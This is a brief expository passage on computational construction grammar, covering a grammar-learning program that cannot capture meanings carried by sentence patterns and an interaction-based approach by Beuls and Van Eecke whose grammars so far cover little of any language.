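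The grammar leaves out the meanings that construction grammarians would most want it to include, those that come from a sentence pattern rather than a particular word. In *Firefighters cut the child free*, for example, the pattern adds the idea that the cutting freed the child. The program can't learn such meanings, including the one in *sneezed the napkin off the table*, because the annotation attaches every meaning to a particular word.

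Children also don't get sentences with the roles already marked. Beuls and Van Eecke have worked on a method closer to how children learn, in which a learner acquires a grammar by communicating in a particular situation. This method includes the interaction that Bunzeck and his colleagues find missing from language models, and researchers can still read the resulting grammar. But as Van Eecke and Beuls acknowledge, the grammars produced this way so far cover very little of any language. These grammars can show that interaction is enough to learn some constructions, but not yet the thousands of idioms and partly fixed expressions that a speaker knows.
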